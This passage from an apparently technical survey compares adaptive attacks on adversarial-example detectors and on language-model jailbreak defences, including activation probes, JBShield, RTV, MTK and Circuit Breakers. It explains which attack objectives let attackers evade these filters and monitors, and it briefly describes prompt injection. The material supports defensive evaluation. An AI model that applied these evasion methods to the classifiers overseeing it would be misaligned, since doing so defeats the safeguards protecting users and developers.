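Now suppose the attacker wants the second label. In the first case the loss is 6 − 1 = 5, and the search can reduce it by lowering the detector's score. In the second case the loss is 4 − 1 = 3, and small changes in the detector's score no longer affect it, so the search changes the classifier's scores instead. This attack, the simplest form of a classifier-targeted attack, succeeds only when the second label scores higher than both the first label and "adversarial".

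Carlini and Wagner chose this way of combining the two scores, out of many, because it stays nearly linear. The best value of c is roughly the inverse of the slope of the loss. Probabilities change by several orders of magnitude during a search, so a value of c that suits the beginning no longer works at the end. G is built from raw scores, which usually change by only about one order of magnitude, so a single c can work throughout.

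### What the knowledge was worth

Grosse and colleagues proposed retraining the classifier with an extra label for altered images. On MNIST, the retrained network caught 98.5% of the attacks made without knowledge of it, and labelled half of the rest correctly. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack directly against the retrained network, the attack succeeded every time. The mean distance between the original and altered images was 2.26, about 10% more than the 2.05 without the defence.

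Gong and colleagues trained a separate detector on the same kind of data. It caught 98% of the attacks made without knowledge of it and none of those made with that knowledge, which used G and needed a mean distance of 2.31. On CIFAR-10, both defences did badly even against attackers who didn't know about them, flagging 40% of ordinary pictures when they caught 70% of attacks.

The detector of Metzen and colleagues is the closest of the ten to an activation probe, because it takes the activations of the classifier's inner layers as input. It caught 99% of attacks made with two older and weaker methods. Carlini and Wagner tested it against their stronger attack, first made without knowledge of the detector. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of these attacks, with a false positive rate of 28%. When the attack was designed with knowledge of the detector, it defeated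 the detector completely. The mean distance between the original and altered photographs rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but people still could not tell them apart.

Real attackers often lack the detector's parameters. To simulate this, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one detector on each half, and built attacks on the first to use against the second. In a version of this test on MNIST, 84% of the attacks built on one Metzen detector also fooled the other. Raising κ brought this to 98% but increased the distance by a further 28%. So an attacker who knew the type of detector and had similar training data did nearly as well as one who had the detector itself.

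Six of the ten defences were much less effective than their designers believed, even against attackers who did not know a defence was in place. Against attackers who knew the defence, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as digits.

The unaware test also ranked the defences in the wrong order. The next table covers four of them on MNIST: the two already described, one by Li and Li that blurs the picture before classifying it, and one by Feinman and colleagues that runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off (a technique called dropout) and flags a picture if the answers vary.

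| Defence | Unaware attacks stopped | Mean distance for an aware attack (2.05 with no defence) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra label (Grosse) | 98.5% | 2.26 |
| Separate detector (Gong) | 98% | 2.31 |
| Blurring (Li) | 80% | 2.05 |
| Dropout (Feinman) | 75% | 3.68 |

Dropout ranked last against attackers who did not know about it, but was by far the hardest detector to beat for those who did. Carlini and Wagner do not give a false positive rate for every row, so the figures in the middle column are not strictly comparable, but the order in the last column does not depend on those rates.

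Blurring failed because averaging neighbouring pixels is the same as adding a layer to the network, so an attacker can run the ordinary search on the longer network. The failure of another of the ten, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, is more instructive for anyone who trains a classifier on known attacks. This detector picked out altered MNIST digits by a statistical pattern that turned out to come from the border of the image. The border is nearly always blank in real digits, and existing attacks happened to leave faint marks there. An attacker who knows this can leave the border alone. The pattern also doesn't exist on CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the frame.

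### Which baseline is fair

If the classifier and the detector are separate models, an evaluator can measure what the detector adds by giving the attacker the classifier and withholding only the detector. Carlini and Wagner point out that this is impossible when one network does both jobs, as in the defence of Grosse and colleagues. Withholding the detector then also withholds the classifier, which by itself makes attacks harder.

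For such defences they compared two attackers who both lacked the target's weights. The first attacked the unprotected classifier and the second attacked the combined network. Both succeeded 98% of the time, with mean distances of 5.1 and 5.3 respectively, so the defence increased the required distance by about 4%. An attacker who has the unprotected classifier's weights needs a distance of only 2.05. Comparing 5.3 with that figure would have made the defence seem to multiply the required distance by about two and a half, when nearly all of the increase came from hiding the weights.

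The same problem arises with language models. When the defence is a separate filter, testers can withhold only the filter from the attacker. But a model retrained to refuse more requests has no separate part to withhold, so its fair baseline is the earlier model under the same restrictions on access.

### A poor loss function can look like a strong defence

Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout made the defence look much stronger than it was. They used the approach that had worked on the other detectors, replacing D(x) with the measure of how much the answers vary, and the defence still caught 60% of the attacks. A tester who stopped there could have honestly reported that most attacks failed even when the attacker had full knowledge of the defence.

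The combined loss function failed because the measure of variation is computed from probabilities rather than raw scores, so no value of c worked and the search kept getting stuck. Carlini and Wagner instead drew several fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and looked for a picture that all the copies would give the same wrong label. If the copies all agree, the answers vary too little for the detector to flag the picture. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times the usual distance from the original picture, though people still could not see the changes. Carlini and Wagner call dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they did not completely break.

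A later paper, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021), describes a more general weakness in objectives that add up two goals, which it calls perturbation waste. An attack that can change the picture only by a limited amount may use most of that amount to make the picture look far more innocent than is needed to pass the detector, while the classifier still gives the correct label. The attempt then counts as a failure, although it would have succeeded if the same amount of change had been better divided between the two goals.

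They tried two remedies. Each step of the "selective" attack targets the classifier if the label is still correct, and the detector if the label is already wrong. The "orthogonal" attack does the same but removes from each step the part that would undo progress on the other goal. They tested both on four detectors that nobody had yet broken, and counted an attack as successful only if it got past the detector with its threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary pictures. With each pixel allowed to change by about 1% of its range, the success rate against a detector that takes the network's activations as input rose from at most 13% in the original evaluation to 83%. Against the other three, it rose from between 2% and 9% to between 93% and 100%.

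The 83% came from the selective attack. The orthogonal attack, by the same researchers with the same knowledge, reached 37% against that detector under the same limit. Against another detector, at a much stricter threshold, the orthogonal attack reached 93% and the selective attack about 50%. Two attacks can therefore differ in strength even when both use full knowledge of the detector. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method to new defences without adapting it.

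### A standard attack that aims at the wrong thing

A recent case suggests that even a large, well-tested set of attacks does not make up for not knowing the defence. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) introduced a defence that gives every label a partner, called a dummy class. Training steers altered pictures towards the dummy class of their true label, and when the system picks a dummy class, it answers with the label that class belongs to. For example, an altered picture of a cat that is classified as "dummy cat" still gets the answer "cat".

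Standard attacks try to make some other output score higher than the true label. Suppose the scores are 3 for cat, 1 for dog, 4 for dummy cat and 0 for dummy dog. Dummy cat beats cat by one point, so the attack has met the standard objective. But the system still answers "cat", because it counts dummy cat as cat. To change the answer, dog or dummy dog would have to beat both cat outputs, and dog, the higher of the two, is three points below dummy cat. The easiest way to meet the standard objective is to raise the dummy cat score, which is what the defence is designed to make attacks do.

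In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote an objective that lowers the scores of the true label and its dummy together. They compared it with AutoAttack, a widely used set of automated attacks, on three versions of the defence, each trained differently. The figures are the share of CIFAR-10 pictures that the system still classified correctly under attack.

| Version of the defence | AutoAttack | Dummy-aware attack |
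|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT with dummy classes | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| Consistency-AT with dummy classes | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| MART with dummy classes | 50.18% | 39.83% |

AutoAttack ran for 4,900 steps and the aware attack for 1,000, and a 100-step version of the aware attack had already brought the first row down to 32.01%, so a lack of computation does not explain the standard attack's weaker results. The aware attack also fully reversed the ranking of the three versions, so the one that looked best under AutoAttack was the worst. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels, the ranking stayed the same. The exact numbers should be treated with some caution, because a chart in the paper gives 56.80% and 26.42% for the defence in the first row, though the gap is about the same size.

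The details of the objective mattered here too. Yu and colleagues found that their attack was weaker when it switched abruptly between the true label and the dummy than when it weighted both smoothly. But Bryniarski and colleagues had done well with an abrupt switch between classifier and detector, so no single objective seems to suit every defence.

### The objection that many attacks are still caught

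In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, a long review of attacks and defences, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) argue that requiring a defence to face an attacker with perfect knowledge sets an unreasonable standard. Larger changes to a picture make a classifier more likely to err, but they also make the attack easier to detect. As the changes grow, the share of attacks that both fool the classifier and escape the detector should therefore rise, peak and then fall.

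Their evidence comes from a detector that two of them had presented with a colleague in Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), *When Not to Classify*. It learns which activations are typical for each label, and flags a picture whose activations are too unusual for the label it received and too typical of another. On CIFAR-10, the joint success rate peaked at about 13% for attackers who knew only the classifier and about 25% for those who also knew the detector. Even at the worst point, the detector caught roughly three quarters of the pictures that fooled the classifier.

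The peak probably comes from the attacker's search rather than from the detector, so it gives little reason for optimism about detectors. The "strength" in these experiments is a weight in the attacker's objective that leads to larger or smaller changes, not a limit on their size. If it were a limit, the best achievable success rate could never fall as strength increased, because an attacker allowed to make large changes could also make small ones. A sensible attacker would use whichever strength works for each picture, and the resulting success rate may be well above the peak.

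The 25% is also a lower bound from one attack, devised by the group that built the detector. Bryniarski and colleagues got past four other detectors most of the time, although the original attack success rates were 13% or less. They did not test this detector, so their results don't change its 25% figure. I'd put little weight on that figure as an estimate of the worst case, but it fits the general pattern, since knowing about the detector nearly doubled the attacker's success.

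Miller and colleagues' argument about realism is stronger. They argue that an attacker can often learn a classifier by querying it or training a copy, but usually can't learn the detector in these ways, and that only an insider would have full knowledge of both. They add that nobody had shown that attacks on a copy of a detector carry over to the original. They overlook the Metzen experiment, where 84% of such attacks carried over, although the attacker there knew the type of detector and had similar data. Whether an attacker can learn about the detector through queries depends on the system. A chatbot that replaces a blocked answer with a refusal gives the attacker some feedback, even if the refusal doesn't reveal which part of the system caused it.

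They are also right that Carlini and Wagner did not report false positive rates consistently, a problem Bryniarski and colleagues avoided by fixing the rate in advance. Their argument about how long attacks take is weaker, because making one took only 0.72 seconds, even though that was about 700 times as long as detecting it.

### What images leave out

These experiments keep the detector and the pictures fixed, so they can show that the attacker's knowledge and objective caused the change in the result. They are much less useful for predicting how large the change will be for a chatbot. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of the field, argues that attacks on language models are less clearly defined than the older image problems, and harder to solve and evaluate.

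Some of the differences between images and text make a language-model defence look safer than it is. An image attack can adjust every pixel slightly and measure whether that helped. A text attack has to change whole tokens, so automated searches tend to be weaker, and a failed search is even poorer evidence that no successful attack exists.

Other differences may help the defender of a language model. An attacker who gets a picture mislabelled has fully succeeded, even if the picture was also altered to escape the detector, whereas disguising a jailbreak can make the model's answer less useful. An image detector also examines a picture the attacker supplies, whereas an output filter examines text the model wrote, which the attacker can influence only indirectly. A jailbreak classifier could still fall from catching 98.5% of attacks to catching none, but only attacks on language-model defences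 can establish how often that happens.

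## Experiments on language-model defences: probes and filters under attacks aimed at them and at something else

Carlini and Wagner attacked each image detector directly, but researchers who compare language-model detectors often test them only on jailbreak prompts written against another system. In a careful example from 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic studied how to detect jailbreaks with little compute. They ranked about ten detectors by compute and accuracy, and warned that a direct attack might change the ranking.

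### A ranking of cheap detectors

Every detector in the study receives only the prompt and has to decide whether it seeks help with biological weapons. Three of them are activation probes. The mean probe uses the plain average described earlier. The moving-average probe has the same kind of weights but scores each token separately and keeps a running score:

eₜ = ½ · sₜ + ½ · eₜ₋₁

where sₜ is the score of token t and e₀ = 0. The final score is the highest value that eₜ reaches anywhere in the prompt. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which five in a row score 1 and the rest score 0. The plain average is 0.005, but the running score climbs to 0.5, then 0.75, and reaches about 0.97 at the fifth harmful token.

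The suffix probe adds a question at the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and uses only the activations at the last token. The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information there. The probe also needs more compute, since the model has to process the extra text.

A fourth detector is a retrained copy of the model's last layer. It shares all the earlier layers with the protected model, so developers can train it to answer "harmful" or "not harmful" without changing the model's behaviour. The remaining detectors are separate classifiers, mostly whole language models of five sizes trained for the same task. The largest, XL, is as big as the protected model.

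The training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about bioweapons. Claude 3.5 models wrote the prompts, which were then disguised with transformations such as translation or a jailbreak template. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biology questions disguised in similar ways, some of which were new to the detectors. The other 2,500 were the red-team prompts mentioned earlier, which people had written during Anthropic's tests of its first Constitutional Classifiers. The harmless test prompts included some from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so false positive rates should be higher than on ordinary traffic.

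The AUROC, a common summary of a classifier's performance over all thresholds, is the area under the curve that plots the share of attacks caught against the false positive rate. Most of that area comes from false positive rates far too high for a public chatbot. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used only rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. If a classifier catches 40% of attacks throughout the first range and 90% throughout the second, its average is 65% on this scale. On a linear scale it would be about 85%, because the second range is ten times as wide.

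The next table lists the main detectors roughly from best to worst on this measure. It gives each detector's computation as a share of the protected model's, and the figures for the probes and the retrained layer are approximate or illustrative.

| Detector | Added computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier, XL | 100% | Best |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | About level with L |
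| Separate classifier, L | 25% | |
| Separate classifier, M | 9% | |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between M and S |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between M and S |
| Separate classifier, S | 2% | |
| Separate classifier, XS | 0.6% | |
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below XS |

The retrained layer roughly matched L with about a sixth of the compute, and retraining up to 16 layers instead of one did not clearly improve the results. The comparison may slightly understate how well the small classifiers can perform, because the researchers trained each on an amount of data proportional to its size, and more data would probably have improved them.

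On prompts like those in training, the retrained layers had about the same error as much smaller classifiers, but they did far better on the test set. Results on familiar prompts therefore did not reliably predict results on new ones, even with no attacker involved. The researchers think the large model's activations help a detector generalise to unfamiliar prompts.

### Why a direct attack could change the order

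The red-teamers knew nothing about these detectors, so their prompts test only how each one handles a non-adaptive attack. The detectors would keep their order in the table under direct attacks only if they all became more vulnerable by a similar amount, and there are reasons to doubt this.

One reason, which Cunningham and colleagues mention, is that the probes are inside the attacked model. An attacker who alters a prompt to change the model's behaviour also changes the probe's input, and can compute that input exactly if the model's weights are public. A separate classifier has its own weights, which the developer can keep private.

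The red-team prompts may also have favoured the probes because the red-teamers were trying to get past text classifiers, which Anthropic had trained on a later version of the same data. Those classifiers have more in common with the study's separate classifiers than with its probes, so if some of the red-teamers' tricks carried over, they would have hurt the separate classifiers more.

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, cut the share of harmful cases that probes caught from 100% to 0%. Some probe designs resisted the attacks better, however, and evasion reduced the model's performance on a complex task. Settling the order in the table would require attacking the separate classifiers just as hard.

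### The weak point of a two-stage filter

Cunningham and colleagues also placed cheap detectors in front of the XL classifier. The first stage treats low-scoring prompts as harmless and forwards the rest. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so the cost of the system is about

cost = c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage forwards. The retrained layer and the moving-average probe worked best as first stages, reducing the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy.

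The probe is the better choice when compute is tight. If the whole system may use only 5% of XL's compute, the retrained layer takes up 4.25 points by itself, leaving enough to forward at most 0.75% of harmless prompts to XL, compared with 4.9% for the probe.

In some settings the two stages together did slightly better than XL alone. The researchers suggest that the two detectors make different mistakes, so the first stage filters out many harmless prompts that XL would have flagged but few attacks. They add that this gain on a fixed test set may not hold against an attacker who can find prompts that reliably avoid triggering the first stage.

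Simple arithmetic shows how much that could matter. The system catches an attack only if the first stage forwards it and the second stage flags it:

detection rate = P(forwarded) × P(flagged, given forwarded)

The system can't catch a larger share of attacks than the first stage forwards. Suppose the first stage forwards 98% of a set of old jailbreaks and the second flags 95% of those, so the system catches 93%. An attacker then finds a kind of prompt that the first stage forwards only 20% of the time. The system now catches at most 20% of these attacks, even if the second stage is perfect. A lower threshold in the first stage makes such prompts harder to find, but it increases f and therefore the compute required.

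Kramár and colleagues tested a variant with two thresholds in their work on Gemini probes. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a language model decides in between. This system consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. The upper threshold doesn't make attacks easier, since the probe still blocks prompts with very high scores. The lower threshold has the same weakness as the first stage of a simple two-stage filter.

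### Failures with no attacker

A detector can also fail even when nobody is trying to evade it, because real prompts differ from its training prompts. Researchers call this distribution shift. The resulting failures can look like successful attacks in a table of results, but they need different remedies.

Kramár and colleagues measured both kinds of failure. They trained probes to recognise prompts that seek help with cyberattacks, using about 3,200 mostly short examples. They then tested the probes on much longer prompts, some close to a million tokens, in which a harmful request came before, after or inside a large amount of computer code. The code was added to make the prompts long, not to fool a probe.

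The mean probe missed 99% of the long attacks. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88%. The researchers' preferred new design, which takes the highest weighted average over any stretch of ten tokens, missed 3%. Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced its miss rate to about 1% but was 22 times as expensive.

Taking the highest score can cause false alarms on very long harmless prompts, because they contain more stretches that might score highly by accident. One probe of this type caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

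Google's version of the moving-average probe had a milder form of the same problem. It missed under 2% of long attacks but flagged about 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about computer security. Its error on the study's overall measure was 8.6%, compared with 6.2% for the mean probe. Anthropic ranked the two probes in the opposite order.

Two differences between the studies may explain why they ranked the same two designs in opposite orders even before anyone had attacked either one. In Google's measure, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Google's training set-up also seems to have suited large probes better than linear ones, as Kramár and colleagues found when they tried it on other tasks.

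The Gemini study also tested jailbreaks that applied publicly known methods to the cyberattack prompts. The preferred probe missed 2.4% of these, while the mean probe missed 70%. For another set of jailbreaks, which the study calls "adaptive red teaming", Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story, and an automatic check confirmed that the answers were still harmful. The preferred probe missed 42% of these prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a filter, missed 21%.

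All the detectors faced the same 431 prompts, which were not fitted to any one of them. Despite its name, this was therefore not an adaptive attack on each detector in the sense used here, and the 42% is a lower bound on what an attacker who knew the probe could achieve. The researchers had first tried revising each prompt according to whether it succeeded, but this did not do significantly better than a single rewrite.

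Training on long prompts cut the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 88% to 1%, but its miss rate on the rewritten requests fell only from 43% to 36%. A developer can expect a fix for long prompts to last, because users do not lengthen their prompts to defeat it. Attackers do adapt to new defences, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

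### JBShield with and without its own score in the attack

Experiments on JBShield, a 2025 defence, test more directly how much an attack gains by targeting the detector. JBShield computes two scores from the activations at a prompt's last token. One measures how far the activations point in a direction associated with harmful content, and the other does the same for a direction associated with jailbreaks. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

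JBShield's designers reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, even against an attack they had adapted to weaken the detection. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) points out that the designers described the attack's objective only briefly and that no code for it was publicly available, so readers could not tell whether the result reflected a strong defence or a weak attack.

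Derya and Sunar gave their attacker full access to the model and to JBShield's directions and thresholds. They based every attack on GCG, the automated search for text to add to a prompt, with at most 600 steps per request. Only the objective changed:

- An attack that aimed only to weaken the model's tendency to refuse had an ASR of 1% to 6%, because JBShield flagged nearly all of its prompts.
- An attack whose objective also included one of JBShield's own scores had an ASR of 41% to 53% in five configurations, with an average of 46.2%.

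Controlling one score was enough because JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are high. The two attacks had the same access and search method, so comparing them gives better evidence of the objective's effect than comparing 46.2% with the designers' 0%.

The percentages exclude requests for which the search produced no candidate prompt. The highest figure, 53.4%, is 47 successes out of 88 candidates, and the matching attack on refusal alone had 6 successes out of 98. If all 100 requests in each run are counted, the five configurations average about 43%.

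Counting this way also affects another of the paper's conclusions. Derya and Sunar argue that the best attack must both weaken refusal and evade the detector. But one version of an attack aimed only at the detector succeeded on 50% of 94 candidates, which is again 47 requests, so there is little evidence that combining the aims helped. The detector-only attack often made the model comply even though it wasn't explicitly designed to. This suggests that JBShield's score and the model's refusal depend on some of the same features, which is a risk for a detector inside the attacked model.

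JBShield also adjusts the activations to steer the model towards refusal when the scores are high. With this steering switched on, the ASR was between 24% and 31%. Recalibrating the detector on different numbers of examples did not remove the weakness either. Derya and Sunar ran a new attack on each recalibrated version and succeeded on 44% to 64% of candidates. These results all come from a single model, and other models might give quite different figures.

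### A rebuilt defence, and the attack on it

Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It is based on the "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. RTV measures how closely a prompt's activations align with this direction at three layers and at the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It learns which combinations are normal for plain harmless prompts and for plain harmful ones, and flags a prompt if

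min(d₊, d₋) > T

where d₊ and d₋ are the prompt's distances from the harmless and the harmful group, and T is the threshold. The distances take account of how much each of the 15 numbers normally varies, and of which ones vary together. A plain harmful request passes, because RTV leaves the model to refuse it. What RTV is meant to catch is a prompt that resembles neither group.

RTV caught all 164 test prompts from the attack on JBShield at a false positive rate of 5%, and 81% of them at a rate of 1%. That attack did not target RTV, so Derya and Sunar also designed two new attacks with full knowledge of the 15 numbers, the groups and the threshold. The more successful one had an ASR of 7%.

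| Test | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Average share caught, nine older attacks | 95% | 90% |
| ASR of the strongest attack aimed at this defence | 53.4% | 7% |

JBShield does better on the older attacks, partly because its designers calibrate it with examples of each attack it will face, whereas RTV has no jailbreak examples. RTV does far better when each defence faces attacks aimed at it. This is a real case of the reversal in the invented example of X and Y, provided that the attack on RTV was about as strong as the one on JBShield.

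There are several reasons to doubt that it was. Derya and Sunar report that the attack on RTV took 13 times as many steps on average (514.5 compared with 39.6). But that average includes the many failed searches that ran until the 600-step limit, while the successful ones averaged 181 steps. They think most searches failed because hiding from RTV conflicts with making the model comply. That may be right, but the figures would be much the same if the searches had simply got stuck.

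The attacks on RTV were also designed only to imitate harmless prompts, although the rule passes prompts that resemble either group. RTV's most awkward result came from PAIR, an attack that uses no information about RTV and has a language model repeatedly rewrite a request in fluent prose. RTV missed 42% of PAIR's prompts, while JBShield missed 23%. If even a fifth of the prompts RTV missed drew harmful answers, PAIR alone would have an ASR above 7%.

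### A detector that offers no slope to follow

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, also follow a prompt through the layers of the model. Their detector, MTK, compares each new prompt with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At every layer, it ranks the prompts in the bank by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless prompts.

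If the ten nearest prompts in the whole bank are all harmless, they occupy positions 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If 40 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, the ten nearest harmless prompts occupy positions 41 to 50 and the average is 45.5. Harmless prompts tend to have low values at every layer, while jailbreaks' values tend to rise and fall because jailbreaks resemble harmful requests at some layers and harmless ones at others. MTK flags a prompt when its sequence of values is unusual compared with those of harmless prompts.

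The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 95% for ordinary attacks and 85% for adaptive ones, but the two figures are not quite comparable. The 95% is for ordinary GCG on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The 85% is both the result on another open model, Vicuna, and the average over all the attack settings the researchers tried on Llama 2. At the setting they chose for comparing detectors on Llama 2, MTK caught 76% of adaptive attacks, a drop of 19 points rather than the 10 suggested by the abstract.

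Zhang and colleagues attacked four other detectors that use a model's internal signals. The table shows the share of attacks each one caught, with thresholds meant to give a 5% false positive rate.

| Detector | Ordinary attack | Aimed attack, Llama 2 | Aimed attack, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
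| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

The four rival defences lost most or all of their ability to detect attacks, except for HSF on Llama 2, which had detected few to begin with and moved from last place to second. The results are strong evidence against the rivals but weaker evidence for MTK, because its scores of 76% and 85% depend on how good the attack on it was.

For at least three of the rivals, the attack's objective included the detector's own score. That was impossible for MTK, whose values come from sorting a list. A tiny change in the activations usually leaves the list's order unchanged, so it doesn't show the search which changes would help. Zhang and colleagues instead wrote three stand-in objectives meant to approximate the positions in the list, and ran the attack for 1,000 steps with each.

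The results suggest that the stand-ins were poor approximations of what MTK measures. With a good approximation, giving evasion more weight in the objective should have lowered the detection rate. With one of the three, the rate instead rose from 75% to 100% and the attack stopped working altogether. With the one the researchers considered strongest, the rate rose and fell with no clear trend. Athalye and colleagues, in their work on image classifiers, would treat results like these as a reason to look for a better attack before crediting the defence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might defeat MTK.

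They also estimate how often an attack both jailbreaks the model and escapes detection, by multiplying its success rate against the model by the share of attacks the detector misses. For MTK on Llama 2 this gives 72% × 24%, or about 17%. The multiplication is valid if the detector misses successful attacks as often as attacks in general. Otherwise the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 24%.

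The highest estimate across all 27 combinations of objective and setting on Llama 2 was 19%. Zhang and colleagues emphasise their average estimate of 7%, but an attacker has no reason to use an average setting. An attacker who could try several settings on each request might do better than 19%.

The choice of a 5% false positive rate matters as much as the choice of attack. A chatbot that wrongly blocked one harmless prompt in twenty would annoy many users. In a separate test with ordinary GCG prompts, which were not designed to evade MTK, MTK caught 93% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate and 74% at 1%. At 0.1%, which is about the rate Anthropic used to compare its production systems, MTK caught 19% and HiddenDetect caught 3%.

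## Re-examinations of published defences

The researchers who designed RTV and MTK also designed the hardest attacks on them. Designers can easily miss the weak point of their own defence, so other researchers sometimes build a new attack on an unchanged defence that had good published results. If the new attack succeeds far more often than the original ones, the original test understated how vulnerable the defence was.

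### Two rounds of image defences

ICLR 2018 accepted nine papers that claimed, without a formal proof, that their defences protected image classifiers against white-box attacks. Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine defences and found that seven relied on "obfuscated gradients". Attackers use gradients in an automated search for small changes to a picture that will fool the classifier. A defence that makes the gradient useless stops this search, even if many successful attacks exist. Some of the seven included a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and others chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded.

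One defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers' strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random resizings and reduced the accuracy to 0%. Of the nine defences, they broke six completely and one partially. The claims made for the other two, which both used adversarial training, held up.

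Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences whose designers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences, almost all already tested this way by their designers, and got past every one. The designers of twelve confirmed the results.

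The attacks used in the original evaluations often had slightly the wrong goal. One detector adds noise to a picture and flags it if the classifier's scores change in an unusual way. Its designers claimed it caught 71.4% of attacks, and they had also tried an attack built to survive the noise. But that attack made the classifier unusually confident, which the detector also flags. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detector caught 17% of these pictures, and none once the attack also allowed for the noise.

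Another defence trained a separate detector for each label, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to resist their attacks. An attacker only has to fool the detector for the wrong label that the classifier has chosen, but the designers' own attack also targeted the detectors for other labels. Correcting this reduced the system's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%, at a false positive rate of 5%.

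Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks described earlier, had been the best automated tool available. It covered four of the thirteen defences, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while the handmade attacks succeeded completely. The argument is convincing for any fixed attack, but less so for a program that reads about a defence and changes its approach, which is close to what Nasr and colleagues built five years later.

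### Circuit Breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed a defence that has no separate classifier for an attacker to evade. It retrains the language model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble those of the original model. The training minimises

c₁ · max(0, cos(r, r′)) + c₂ · ‖r − r′‖

where r is the original model's activation vector and r′ the retrained model's. The first term applies to harmful text. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so this term turns the new activations away from the old ones. The second term applies to harmless text and keeps the activations where they were. Its weight c₂ starts at zero and rises until it equals c₁.

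When the retrained model begins a harmful answer, the text should break down or turn into a refusal. Zou and colleagues argue that this works against any attack, because every attack has to make the model produce the harmful answer, and producing it involves the activations that they changed. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average ASR over ten tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

The most successful of these attacks on Llama 3, with a success rate of 9.6%, directly changed the vectors that the model computes from its input, so it could use inputs that match no real words. Zou and colleagues call this an unrealistically strong attacker, which made the low success rate look impressive.

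Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found the same figure suspicious. An attack that can change the input vectors without limit should nearly always succeed, so a low rate suggests that the search is failing. They changed the optimisation method and the starting point, which raised the ASR on Llama 3 from 9.6% to 51.7%. They then generated 20 responses at intervals during each attack and counted a success if any of them was harmful, which raised the ASR to 100%. On the Mistral version of the defence, the same two steps raised the ASR from 15.7% to 57.2% and then to 100%.

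The increase from 51.7% to 100% came from trying each request repeatedly, so the increase from 9.6% to 51.7% is better evidence that the original search was weak.

The same attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so the result cannot show whether the defence helps against weaker attackers or how it compares with other defences. The attack requires the model's weights, so it matters mainly for open-weight models, and Schwinn and Geisler recommend it chiefly as a sanity check. Nasr and colleagues later reached 100% on Zou and colleagues' defence with ordinary text, but their attack still used the model's probabilities for a target answer, which a chat window does not normally show.

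### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The largest re-examination of language-model defences is *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. The researchers attacked twelve defences, most of which are meant to stop prompt injection, an attack closely related to jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

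Nasr and colleagues divide the defences into four families:

- Prompting defences add instructions. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt that an automated search has optimised to prevent harmful answers.
- Training defences change the model. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it on examples of injected instructions. Nasr and colleagues also put Circuit Breakers here, although its designers presented it as an alternative to training against particular attacks.
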